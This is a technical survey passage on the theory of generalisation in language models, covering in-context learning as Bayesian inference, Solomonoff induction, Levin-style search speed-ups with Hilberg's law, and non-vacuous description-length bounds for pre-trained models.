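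Another setting in the same paper is closer to generalisation. The system trains on examples of many concepts, treats each concept's examples as a single item at a higher level, and must then produce problems and solutions for concepts it was not trained on. One objection is that someone must choose the concepts and the distinguishers. Ng replies that useful concepts become common because they meet needs, and that the distinguishers must be more accurate than the performance they assess. Proof checkers meet this accuracy requirement for mathematics. However, the definition has no rule for combining results on different concepts into one score.

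*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) describes the range of solvable problems through the parts of their solutions. Let P be a finite set of primitives, such as comparing, retrieving or verifying, and C a set of ways to combine them, such as sequencing, branching and recursion. The closure L(P, C) contains everything one can build by applying C repeatedly to P. If C includes a recursive operation and results can serve as inputs to further steps, the closure is infinite, just as 0 and "add one" generate all the natural numbers.

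Momennejad and Raileanu acknowledge that an infinite closure is easy to get, so they look for the smallest P and C whose closure covers the relevant tasks. The measurements they propose include counting how often the same primitive appears in unrelated kinds of task, testing solutions with more steps than any in training, and changing the environment while keeping the primitives fixed. They report no experiments with these measures, but they cite work in which researchers extracted the internal signature of an operation from a model solving a route-planning problem, then inserted it to get the model to use the operation on other tasks.

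This framework provides a formal vocabulary for the view that the new mathematical proofs are recombinations, but it too does not explain how a model finds the right combination. Momennejad and Raileanu consider the objection that composition may simply emerge from more data and computation. They answer that scale alone does not provide interpretability or efficient learning from few examples. That is a reason to want explicit primitives, but it does not show that large models lack them. The proposed measurements could test whether they do.

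| Definition | Can one compute or estimate it? | Where do the task weights come from? | Does it separate new tasks from memorised ones? | Does it count cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Only by approximation | The reference machine | No | Slow learning loses reward; computation is free |
| Chollet | Only through benchmarks | The chosen scope | Yes, if training data are known | Data, but not computation |
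| Dhar and colleagues | Yes, by sampling | The chosen Q | Only if Q leaves out known tasks | No |
| Ng | Yes, for given distinguishers | No rule | Only in the setting with unseen concepts | No |
| Momennejad and Raileanu | Not yet | There are none | Proposed tests of recombination | Size of the set of primitives |

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Learning theory can prove more when the tasks are random. A task is a distribution over pairs of an input x and an answer y, and a meta-distribution is a distribution over tasks. Training draws many tasks from the meta-distribution and some examples of each. At test time, the model receives a prompt with k examples of a new task and must answer a further input. Its weights stay fixed, so it must have learned in training a procedure for learning from examples. The i.i.d. assumption applies to tasks as well as to examples.

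Xie and colleagues' 2022 account, in which each document has a hidden concept, describes this procedure as Bayesian inference. A model that has learned the distribution of documents exactly would predict

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, c) · p(c | prompt),

summed over concepts c (or integrated, if they form a continuum). The examples in the prompt shift probability towards the concepts that fit them. The earlier construction of a low-loss model that fails at this does not contradict the account, which describes the ideal predictor.

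Suppose a model is trained on two families of tasks in which x is either 1 or −1. In "copy" tasks the answer is x, and in "flip" tasks it is −x. 90% of the training tasks are copy tasks, and 10% of the example answers are wrong. Before any examples, the odds of flip to copy are 1 to 9. An example that fits flip is nine times as likely under flip as under copy, so it multiplies the odds by nine. After one such example the two families are equally probable, after two the probability of flip is 90%, and after three it is 98.8%. A family that starts at zero probability, such as "always answer 1", stays there whatever the prompt contains. In this account, the prompt can only change the probabilities of families that were in training, so a new task must belong to one of those families.

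Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, turn this account into a theorem about finite training data. Their setting is a mixture of several families of regression tasks with squared loss. A model's average error splits exactly into two parts:

risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian predictor's, and further training can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains for the ideal predictor, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it. In the copy–flip case, this variance is 0.36 before any examples. It rises to 1 after one example that fits flip, because the two families are then equally likely, and falls to 0.36 after a second and about 0.05 after a third.

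For a simplified transformer that computes m features and is trained on N prompts of p examples each, they prove that the Bayes gap is at most m/(pN) + 1/N plus a term that falls as m grows, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that the error from not knowing which family a task belongs to shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example is, on average, evidence against every wrong family. The bound on the gap applies only to a network that gives all examples equal attention, but their experiments used the ordinary GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. A formula containing both pN and N explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, whereas formulas with N alone or p alone explained 3% and 2%. After a few examples, the trained network was almost as accurate as a Bayesian predictor that knew the task's family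 in advance.

The ideal predictor is ideal only because its prior is the meta-distribution itself, but splitting the error is still useful because it separates what more training can improve from what it cannot. However, real text has no explicit list of families, and users often give instructions without examples. In *Pelican Soup Framework*, Chiang and Yogatama (2026) try to cover both unseen instructions and prompts whose label words are unrelated to the task by modelling a knowledge base and the links between words and their senses. They derive a bound on the loss of in-context learning within that framework.

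### When the test tasks come from elsewhere

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, allow the test tasks to come from a different meta-distribution. (This Liu and Xie are not the researchers of the same names whose 2022 work came up earlier.) They measure the difference by a Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. They apply it twice. The distance between two tasks is the cost of moving the examples of one onto those of the other, and the distance W(P, Q) between two meta-distributions is the cost of moving tasks, at those prices. Their theorem is

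risk on Q ≤ risk on P + C · W(P, Q).

It assumes limits on how fast the loss and the prediction can change. If L_ℓ is the limit for the loss and L_f is the limit for the prediction as the examples and the input change, then C = L_ℓ · (L_f + √2 · max(1, L_f)).

The copy and flip tasks, now without wrong answers, show how the bound behaves. Turning copy into flip moves every answer from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1, so the two tasks are 2 apart. The loss is the absolute difference between answer and prediction, which is at most 2 for predictions between −1 and 1. If a predictor ignores the prompt's examples and always copies x, L_ℓ and L_f are both 1, so C is about 2.41. With 10% flip tasks in training, this predictor's training risk is 0.2.

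| Share of flip tasks at test | W(P, Q) | Bound on risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 4.55 | 2.00 |

The bound is informative for a small shift, but once the share of flip tasks reaches about 47%, it exceeds 2, the largest possible loss, and so excludes nothing. A predictor that uses one example to infer whether the task is copy or flip, and answers accordingly, makes no errors in any row. Yet C is the same for this predictor, and its bound with only flip tasks is 4.35. The distance measures how much the mix of tasks has changed, but not whether the examples in the prompt reveal the change.

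A further theorem covers a model trained on T tasks with N examples each and tested with k examples. Its error, beyond that of the best predictor in the class, is at most a constant times

T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + 1/N + W(P, Q),

where s measures the complexity of the meta-distribution and d is the number of dimensions of an input and its answer together. With 20 input dimensions and one for the answer, halving the k term takes 2²¹ times as many examples, about two million times. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments on linear functions with 20 inputs, trained transformers closely matched ordinary least squares once the prompt had more than 20 examples. The theorem is therefore far too pessimistic for this case, although they prove faster rates for data with fewer effective dimensions.

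This setting counts the examples needed in training and in the prompt, but not the computation or the thinking tokens. Applying it to language models would also require a meta-distribution for real text, which no one has written down, and a suitable distance between tasks. In mathematics, changing one symbol can make a true statement false. A model that judges both statements correctly must change its answer sharply between two almost identical inputs, so L_f is large and the bound is useless even for a small shift. Conversely, a problem translated into French could be far from the original in this distance but no harder for the model.

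## Stating the goal as universal prediction or as speed on new problems

The Bayesian account of in-context learning starts from a list of tasks with a probability for each, and nobody has such a list for real text. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a list of every program, which covers anything a computer could generate. Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging over all these programs, and several researchers now describe language models as approximations to it. A newer proposal keeps the mathematics but changes the goal from prediction to speed on new problems. When a computer can check solutions, even blind search eventually finds one, so on this view a theory should explain how much time a model saves by having learned.

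### A mixture of all programs

Solomonoff's method favours short programs in the same way that Legg and Hutter's measure later favoured simple environments:

1. Choose a universal machine, which is one that can run any program. Give each program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for every bit.
2. After seeing a text x, keep only the programs whose output begins with x.
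3. Add up their weights. The total, M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), is the Solomonoff prior of x.
4. Give the next symbol a the probability M(xa)/M(x), the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing a next.

Suppose the text so far is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it. A 12-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 22-bit program prints the same ten digits and then only 1s. The first program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second because it is 10 bits shorter, so the predicted probability that the next digit is 0 is 99.9%. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits and is excluded. Programs may also read coin flips while they run, so the mixture includes random sources such as a loaded die.

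In the copy-and-flip example, a task that started with probability zero stayed there whatever the prompt contained. Here every computable source μ starts with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. It follows that M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every text x. Taking logarithms, predicting with M instead of the true source costs at most K(μ) extra bits of log loss in total, however long the text. The expected squared error at each step is at most ln 2 times the KL divergence in bits. The total squared error over an endless text is therefore at most

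K(μ) · ln 2.

For a source of 1,000 bits that is 693, or less than 0.0007 per symbol over the first million symbols.

The bound does not assume i.i.d. data or separate training from testing. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest treating the whole training corpus as the beginning of x, with a user's prompt coming later in the same text. But the bound limits only the total error, so all the mistakes could fall on the few hard passages that matter most. If the source of human text takes a trillion bits to describe, the permitted total error is 693 billion, which guarantees little until the text is much longer than that.

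No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever produce more. Running more programs for longer gives an estimate of M(x) that rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far below it the estimate still is.

### Language models as approximations

If the Bayesian account is right, a network trained on the outputs of random programs should move towards Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network this way in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a programming language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and used outputs of up to 256 symbols as training data.

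Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Every network's log loss was below a loose upper limit that Grau-Moya and colleagues had calculated from the generating programs, which the networks never saw. The transformers also gained a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, that they had not trained on. In separate experiments, networks that had trained directly on simpler sources or on the algorithmic tasks were tested on sequences of 1,024 symbols. The transformers had done best at the training length but did not generalise to this longer one. Young and Witbrock suspect that the cause was how these transformers encoded positions, since they had never seen a position beyond 256.

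Grau-Moya and colleagues also prove that such training converges to Solomonoff induction as the limits on programs, running time and data go to infinity. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the target and that training finds it. They call these assumptions unrealistic and the conclusion tautological.

The link to Solomonoff induction is weaker for ordinary language models, which learn from human text. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have established it formally. They build a family of programs from a trained model. Each program contains a compressed copy of the text x, which the model can decode, and a random seed for continuing the text. These are only some of the programs that print x, so their total weight, M̄(x), is at most M(x). A lower training loss shortens the compressed copy and so increases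 M̄(x).

The inequality is correct, but it does not show that M̄(x) is close to M(x). For example, a program of perhaps 1,000 bits prints the first million binary digits of π, so M is at least 2^(−1,000) for that string. A model that predicts the digits no better than a coin needs about a million bits to encode them, which puts M̄ near 2^(−1,000,000). *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) points out that a rising lower bound need not converge to the quantity it bounds, and that a later version of Wan and Mei's work assumes that the two quantities are close. The construction also builds the model's weights into the universal machine without counting their length. For 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the formula leaves out 128 billion bits of description. The same construction would work with any predictor,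 even one that only counts letters.

Zenil and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy objective does not weight programs by length. They accept that a network could still learn such a weighting, so they tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters as predictors of digit sequences. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts each symbol from how often it has occurred so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three models nearest the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit a mixture that gives the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,000. The results are therefore evidence against such a weighting in most of these models, but not clearly in those three, and the test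 did not include the largest models.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) defend the Bayesian view in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, but they report another deviation from it. If the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's present forecast must equal the average of its future ones, and other researchers have found that leading language models systematically violate this condition. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the exact optimum of training. The violations therefore don't refute the theorem, but it is unclear how much Bayesian behaviour remains when a model is only close to the optimum.

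### Close on average, far off on rare tasks

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, answer this question for predictors whose KL divergence from the mixture is at most η bits. On a source μ, such a predictor has a total squared error of at most a constant times

K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ)).

The exact mixture has only the first term. A better proof could not remove the second, because for infinitely many sources some predictor within the allowed gap reaches an error of this size. The construction resembles the earlier one that broke in-context learning while barely raising the loss. It takes a text whose opening has probability q under the mixture and replaces the N predictions after that opening with coin flips. This adds at most qN bits to the divergence, since the mixture rarely produces the opening, but it adds N/2 to the squared error on that text. With q = 2^(−30) and a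 gap of 0.01 bits, N can be 10.7 million, and the added error is over 5 million.

However, the average extra error, with each source weighted by its share of the mixture, is at most η · ln 2, or 0.007 in this example. A model can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and still fail badly on a rare kind of task. Li and Teng also prove an intermediate result. If no source is more than C times as likely at test time as in training, the average extra error is at most a constant times log C + Cη. For a family of tasks with a billionth of the training weight, C is a billion, and their exact formula gives a limit of about 7 million with the same 0.01-bit gap. If developers raise the family's share of the training data to 1%, and training still gets within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, the limit falls to about 9.

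The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for the exact mixture. If two machines' program lengths differ by at most c bits, Li and Teng's limit contains the term 4^c · η, and 4^c is about a million when c = 10. Their results cover finite training sets, but only for test sequences of the same length as those in training, so they do not cover length generalisation.

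None of these results is a theorem about training a language model on text. Solomonoff's bound and Li and Teng's theorems hold for any predictor that equals or nearly equals the universal mixture, however it arose. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised training run on artificial data. Applying these results to a model trained on web pages is reasoning by analogy, since nobody has shown that human text resembles the universal mixture or measured how close training comes to it.

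### When a verifier exists

For problems that come with a verifier, *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) sets the goal as solving new problems faster, rather than prediction. A program that lists every possible answer, shortest first, and tests each one would find a solution whenever one exists, without having learned anything. Learning therefore cannot improve the accuracy that is eventually possible on such problems, and can only reduce the time needed to solve them.

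In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that wastes as little time as possible when nothing is known about the problem. It runs all programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the running time, and tests everything they print. If a solver A has ℓ(A) bits and needs time T_A, the search needs at most

T_U ≤ 2^(ℓ(A)) · T_A,

leaving aside the overhead of switching between programs and checking their output. The factor does not depend on the particular problem, only on the length of the solver.

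The factor can still be enormous. For a solver of 40 bits it is 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², so the search can take up to 35,000 years on a job that the solver finishes in one second. Solomonoff saw in the 1980s that experience can shorten the solver's description. If a routine keeps turning up in past solutions, the learner can give it a short name, just as mathematicians write "by Cauchy–Schwarz" and leave out the proof. If such routines account for 30 of the 40 bits, only 10 remain to be guessed, so the factor falls to 1,024 and the search takes about 17 minutes.

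A language model writes a chain of thought at random, one token after another, instead of running a list of programs, so Achille and Soatto need a different measure of time. The length of a successful chain is not enough, because it ignores how likely the model is to produce that chain. Suppose a machine can find an n-bit password only by trying every possibility. If it guesses the first k bits at random and tries all values of the rest, it succeeds after 2^(n−k) steps, but with probability 2^(−k). Guessing shortens the successful run without improving the search. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length T(h) of a chain h by its probability ν(h) and call the result the proper time, which in this example is 2ⁿ for every k. A search that keeps many partial chains open, and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability, reaches the solution within twice the proper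 time.

For a chain of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the proper time is about 6 × 10⁴⁸. Real models are far faster because many chains lead to a correct answer. Achille and Soatto account for this by adding up the probabilities of all successful chains. If a model succeeds within 10,000 tokens in 5% of its attempts, restarting it after every 10,000 tokens produces a success in 200,000 tokens on average. If training raises the rate to 10%, the average halves, a gain of one bit. If each attempt instead runs to its end, even a small chance of a chain that never stops makes the expected time infinite.

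### How much time past data can save

The central result follows almost directly from the definition. The proper time of a chain h is T(h) · 2^(ℓ(h)), where ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h) is the length of h in the code that the model implies. Let ℓ(h|D) be the length after the model has learned from data D. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D).

Replacing the model with the best possible compressor turns the right-hand side into K(h) − K(h|D), the algorithmic mutual information I(h:D) between the solution and the data. This is the number of bits by which the data shorten the shortest description of the solution. Achille and Soatto prove that the log of the maximum speed-up equals this quantity. Information in a prompt speeds up the search in the same way. In the 40-bit example, a hint that supplied the last 10 bits would reduce the 17 minutes to one second.

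Suppose a source q generates both the past data and the new solution, independently of each other. The data can then help with the solution only by giving information about q, so the log of the speed-up is at most K(q), the complexity of the source. If the source has a complexity of 20 bits, past data can speed up the search by a factor of at most about a million, however much data there is. Surprisingly, data drawn from the Solomonoff prior would give a universal solver almost no help with the next problem, because the prior can be defined in a few lines. This may help explain why training on random programs transferred only slightly to other tasks, although those networks did not start out as universal solvers and still had general skills to learn.

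### Hilberg's law

How much a solver can learn from human text therefore depends on whether the text's source has a short description. The evidence on this concerns Hilberg's law, which states that two adjacent stretches of n tokens share information proportional to n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.8, doubling the length of both stretches multiplies the shared information by 1.74. A source with a fixed number of parameters and a limited memory can't follow this law indefinitely, because its past tokens provide information only about those parameters and the current contents of the memory.

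*Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) reports that Wolfgang Hilberg saw about a dozen data points lie roughly on a line and conjectured that the entropy of a text grows as the square root of its length. *L²M* (2025), a paper on language models with long contexts, distinguishes this from a relaxed form, which concerns only the shared information and allows each token to stay somewhat unpredictable. Achille and Soatto need only the relaxed form. The evidence for it has improved since 1990. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) reports estimates of the exponent β near 0.8 from corpora of billions of tokens, with little difference between languages or scripts. These estimates come from a compression program, which can miss regularities, and a finite corpus cannot prove that growth never stops. Achille and Soatto respond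 that a learner who does not know the limit must always be ready to store more, as if there were none.

The Santa Fe process, a simple artificial source, shows how Hilberg's law can arise. It starts with an infinite list of yes/no facts, each settled by a coin flip before any text exists. The text is a series of statements, each giving the number of a fact and whether it is true. A statement is about fact k with probability proportional to k^(−1/β), so a few facts come up often and most come up rarely. A text of n statements mentions about n^β different facts, and the value of each is unpredictable only at its first mention. Two texts share the values of the facts that both mention, which leads to the law.

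Achille and Soatto extend the law to training data of n tokens and a solution of T tokens, and derive

log₂(speed-up) ≈ T^β − β · T / n^(1−β).

For β = 0.8 and a solution of 10,000 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Training tokens | Speed-up in bits | Shortfall from the maximum of 1,585 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,080 | 505 |
| 1 billion | 1,458 | 127 |
| 1 trillion | 1,553 | 32 |

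Longer solutions gain more from learning, and more data help at a diminishing rate. Even so, a shortfall of 32 bits means that the search takes about four billion times as long as it would with unlimited data. To hold the shortfall constant, the data must grow as T^(1/(1−β)), which is T⁵ for β = 0.8, so twice the length takes 32 times the data. (The 2025 paper's own example uses an exponent of 1.25, which does not follow from its formula.)

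The numbers in the table are not literal estimates, because Hilberg's law specifies only a proportion and the formula sets the unknown constant to 1. If the constant were 0.01, the maximum would be 16 bits instead of 1,585, which changes the time by a factor of 2^1,569. A related prediction about loss is also inaccurate. Dębowski notes that using β = 0.8 in formulas for the Santa Fe process implies that the avoidable part of the loss falls as the 0.2 power of the amount of data and the 0.25 power of the number of parameters. An influential set of measurements found 0.095 and 0.076, although later experiments vary widely.

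A harder problem is that a learner of the Santa Fe process has nothing to generalise. It can only memorise facts, because knowing one fact does not help it predict another. Dębowski remarks that a source can need a large memory without having complex structure. Achille and Soatto suggest reading the facts as theorems or subroutines that a learner can call by name, in which case a stored fact does help with new problems. But Hilberg's law is compatible with both readings, so the law alone cannot show that a learner gets methods as well as facts from text.

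### What happens when time is free

If a developer rewards a model only for correct answers and sets no limit on its time, blind search earns the maximum reward. Such a model, which Achille and Soatto call a savant, must be able to run any program but need not learn anything else from data. If a task takes time τ without learning and the time limit is T, the model needs at least log₂(τ/T) bits from its data. For a task of 2⁴⁰ steps, a limit of 2¹⁰ steps requires 30 bits, 2³⁰ requires 10, and 2⁴⁰ requires none. Achille and Soatto conclude that making models larger and giving them more time could at some point reduce what they learn, even as their scores improve. To prevent this, they propose subtracting a penalty for time from the reward.

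The theorem shows that such a model could manage without learning, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Present systems are also very far from this regime on hard problems. In the earlier example, a 20-step proof with 1,000 possible techniques at each step allows 10⁶⁰ sequences, or about 2¹⁹⁹. A model that finds the right one within four million tokens, about 2²², needs about 177 bits of guidance, which could come from its training, the wording of the problem, or early signs that an approach is failing. Only training counts as learning from past data, and nobody has yet measured how much each source contributes.

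### Simple models and complex worlds

Achille and Soatto present their results as a challenge to the view that simplicity helps learning. Description-length bounds give stronger guarantees for predictors with short descriptions, but the possible speed-up is greatest when the data source is complex.

Much of the conflict disappears when the definitions are compared. The classical bound concerns the complexity of the learned predictor, whereas K(q) is the complexity of the world. A speed-up is a ratio, so a large one does not imply a fast solver. Suppose that in one world every problem has a 10-bit solver. Blind search is then 1,024 times slower than running the solver directly, and data can speed it up by at most that factor. In another world the solvers have 40 bits, 30 of which occur in past data. Learning speeds up search there by a factor of about a billion, but 10 bits remain to be found,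 so the trained solver is only as fast as an untrained one in the first world. Compression still matters in both worlds, because each bit saved in describing the solution halves the search time.

A disagreement remains about what a model should keep from its training data. Some classical error bounds get worse as the weights hold more information about the training set. Achille and Soatto want the weights to hold as much as possible, since a fact that was useless in training may be the missing step in a later proof. The journal version, *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2026), adds the condition "within the limit of what the model can store and retrieve". With a very large training set, a model can store a lot of information and still have a low error bound. For example, a predictor with a billion-bit description that fits 10 trillion i.i.d. examples has a guaranteed error below 0.01%.

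The verifier makes the larger difference. A misleading memory leads to a wrong answer unless a verifier rejects it, in which case only the time spent trying it is lost. In Achille and Soatto's own example, an animal that has memorised how fast a feather falls reacts sooner than one that works it out from physics, but it would be wrong in a vacuum. So the classical preference for rules that carry over to new cases still applies wherever nobody can check the answer.

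### From the best possible solver to a trained one

Achille and Soatto call their restriction to verifiable problems "admittedly narrow". It suits proofs in Lean and code with reliable tests. Most questions people ask language models have no such check, so a model must learn from data what counts as a good answer, which brings back the classical problem of error on new cases. Their theory does not cover problems where a model must both learn what counts as a good answer and find one.

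The quantities in the theorems, K(h), K(q) and I(h:D), are uncomputable, and they ignore how long it takes to extract information from data. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the effect of limited time with a row of cells, one of which contains a 1. If there are 1,024 cells, the full row holds 10 bits about the position of the 1, but a learner with time to read only half the cells gets 5.5 bits on average. Epiplexity is one attempt to account for this limit by measuring the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract.

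The theorems also describe the most that any solver could gain, and they do not involve gradient descent. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that their scaling law assumes a learner that recognises and stores a useful fact the first time it sees it, whereas a real model has to see it several times. They also assume that the training data and the new problems come from the same source, although a hard problem may depend on facts that are very rare in the training text. One could measure an actual model's speed-up in bits by comparing how many tokens it needs per success before and after training, but the equation would then only restate the measurement. Predicting the speed-up would require knowing which regularities gradient descent learns from a given text, and after how many examples.

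## What can be proved about pre-training, and what the data contribute

Unlike the theorems about universal prediction and search, description-length bounds apply to language models trained on real text. They require a short description of the model, and a list of billions of weights is too long, so researchers first have to compress the network. Most of the progress on these bounds has come from better compression and better ways of counting the training data.

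### How to compute a bound

The first non-vacuous bounds for language models came from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose what counts as one example. The tokens of a document depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each whole document as one i.i.d. draw. Its loss is the average number of bits per token.
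2. Compress the model. The weights start at random values, which anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Training may change them only in ways that a short list of numbers determines. Rounding these numbers to a few levels and encoding them gives a description of B bits.
3. Smooth the predictions. Log loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual token a probability close to zero. The smoothed model therefore gives each token (1 − α) times its original probability plus α/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. With V = 50,257 and α = 0.1, no token can cost more than 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.
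4. Add a penalty for complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training documents,

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √((B ln 2 + 2 ln B + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

where Δ is the range of the smoothed loss, 18.8 bits in this example. Lotfi and colleagues measured the training loss on a random sample of 10,000 documents. This adds a small further penalty but cuts the computation from three days on eight GPUs to 45 minutes on one.

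They applied the procedure to the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 124 million weights, and to OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. These are the results in bits per token:

| Model | Measured loss on held-out text | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in compressed form | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Trained normally | 4.35 | 70.76 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | – |

The bound for the normal model is vacuous. The compressed model has a non-vacuous guarantee, but it performs poorly and often writes ungrammatical text. The compression has to be severe. By a rough calculation, if the 9 billion tokens were 9 million documents, a penalty of 1.6 bits would allow a description of about 190,000 bits, or one bit for every 660 weights.

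Four larger models, with up to 849 million weights, had slightly better bounds, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, so having more weights did not itself weaken the bounds. Lotfi and colleagues got worse bounds when they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

A corpus has far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counted every token as an example could allow a much longer description of the model. But tokens are not independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) handles this dependence with martingales, the mathematical model of a fair game.

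At each position, the model has an expected loss, averaged over the true distribution of the next token given the preceding text. Subtracting the loss on the actual next token leaves a difference that is zero on average, whatever the preceding text was. The running total of these differences therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game with limited stakes. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total is likely to drift, and it gives almost the same formula as before, with m now the number of tokens.

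With the new count, ordinary compression is enough to obtain a guarantee. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, rounded to two bits each, has a description of about 14 billion bits. On a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, with a loss range of 18 bits, the penalty is only about 1.1 bits. Lotfi and colleagues report a bound of 4.28 bits per token for this model, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. People used this model in practice, and the bound required no change to its training.

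The bound was worse for larger models, at about 4.5 bits with 13 billion weights and between 6.1 and 6.4 with 70 billion (the paper gives two figures). The larger models had lower training losses, but at 70 billion weights the penalty in the rough calculation rises to 3.6 bits. Choosing a model by these bounds would wrongly favour the smallest.

One might suspect that such bounds only reflect simple statistics, such as which word tends to follow which. Lotfi and colleagues checked this with Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of how often it followed the last few tokens. They compared these with GPT-2 models that could see equally few tokens:

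| Previous tokens visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for GPT-2 (bits) | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Bound for Markov chain (bits) | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |

With longer contexts, the table of counts becomes too large to describe briefly, whereas the network's description does not grow in this way. The word-counting methods tested therefore cannot achieve a bound of 7.6 bits.

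Counting tokens means the guarantee no longer covers new contexts. It limits the average loss on next tokens redrawn after passages from the training data. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many passages have many plausible next tokens, so a model can't do well by memorising the one that followed. They also estimated this average loss for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak evidence, because almost any measure that improves with model size would correlate strongly with accuracy across these four models.

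### Bounds that improve with scale

Developers usually train larger models on more data. Experiments suggest that, for a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest with about 20 training tokens per weight, and theorists call training at this ratio compute-optimal. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derive a bound for this case in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*.

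Azuma's inequality uses the largest possible swing in the loss on each token. Finzi and colleagues prove a sharper inequality that uses the observed swings. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and r the number of bits per weight after rounding. The complexity per token is C = r · (N/D) · ln 2, apart from a negligible term. The bound adds four penalties to the training loss. The table gives their sizes for a typical case with 3 bits per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, which makes C about 0.10. The unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits.

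| Penalty | Formula | Size in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss of random guessing | C ln V | 1.13 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens, Σ | Σ√C, with Σ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Cost of smoothing | √(2C) | 0.46 |
| Loss added by rounding the weights | measured | 0.10 |

The total is about 1.7 nats, or 1.8 using the paper's more rounded numbers. A model of this kind has a measured training loss of about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees that its compressed copy has a loss below about 3.7 nats. Random guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats. With the same C and α = 0.1, the formula based on Azuma's inequality would give a penalty of about 3 nats before adding the term for rounding.

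Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, whose developers published both the training data and intermediate versions. The bound fell as the models grew, roughly in step with the training loss. The variation Σ fell towards a floor of 0.27, and larger models also lost less accuracy when rounded to four bits. The comparison excludes the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding broke it. But these two penalties contribute only a fraction of a nat. The two large penalties depend on C, which stays constant if N/D and r are constant, so this version of the bound cannot show that the gap vanishes with scale.

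That would require larger models to need fewer bits per weight. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that they do, by describing a network's training run instead of its weights. A "teacher" network learns from real text. A "student" network uses a fixed random seed to generate numbered candidates for its own next training batch. A selection rule chooses one candidate, in such a way that the choices follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only has to list the numbers of the chosen ones.

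The number of bits needed to describe each step is close to the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over batches. If the divergence is 1,000 bits, recording the choice of batch takes at most about 1,025 bits on average, whereas writing out a batch of a million tokens at 4 bits each would take 4 million. Finding the right candidate could require some 2^1,000 attempts, but a bound needs only the length of the description, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the length without producing the description.

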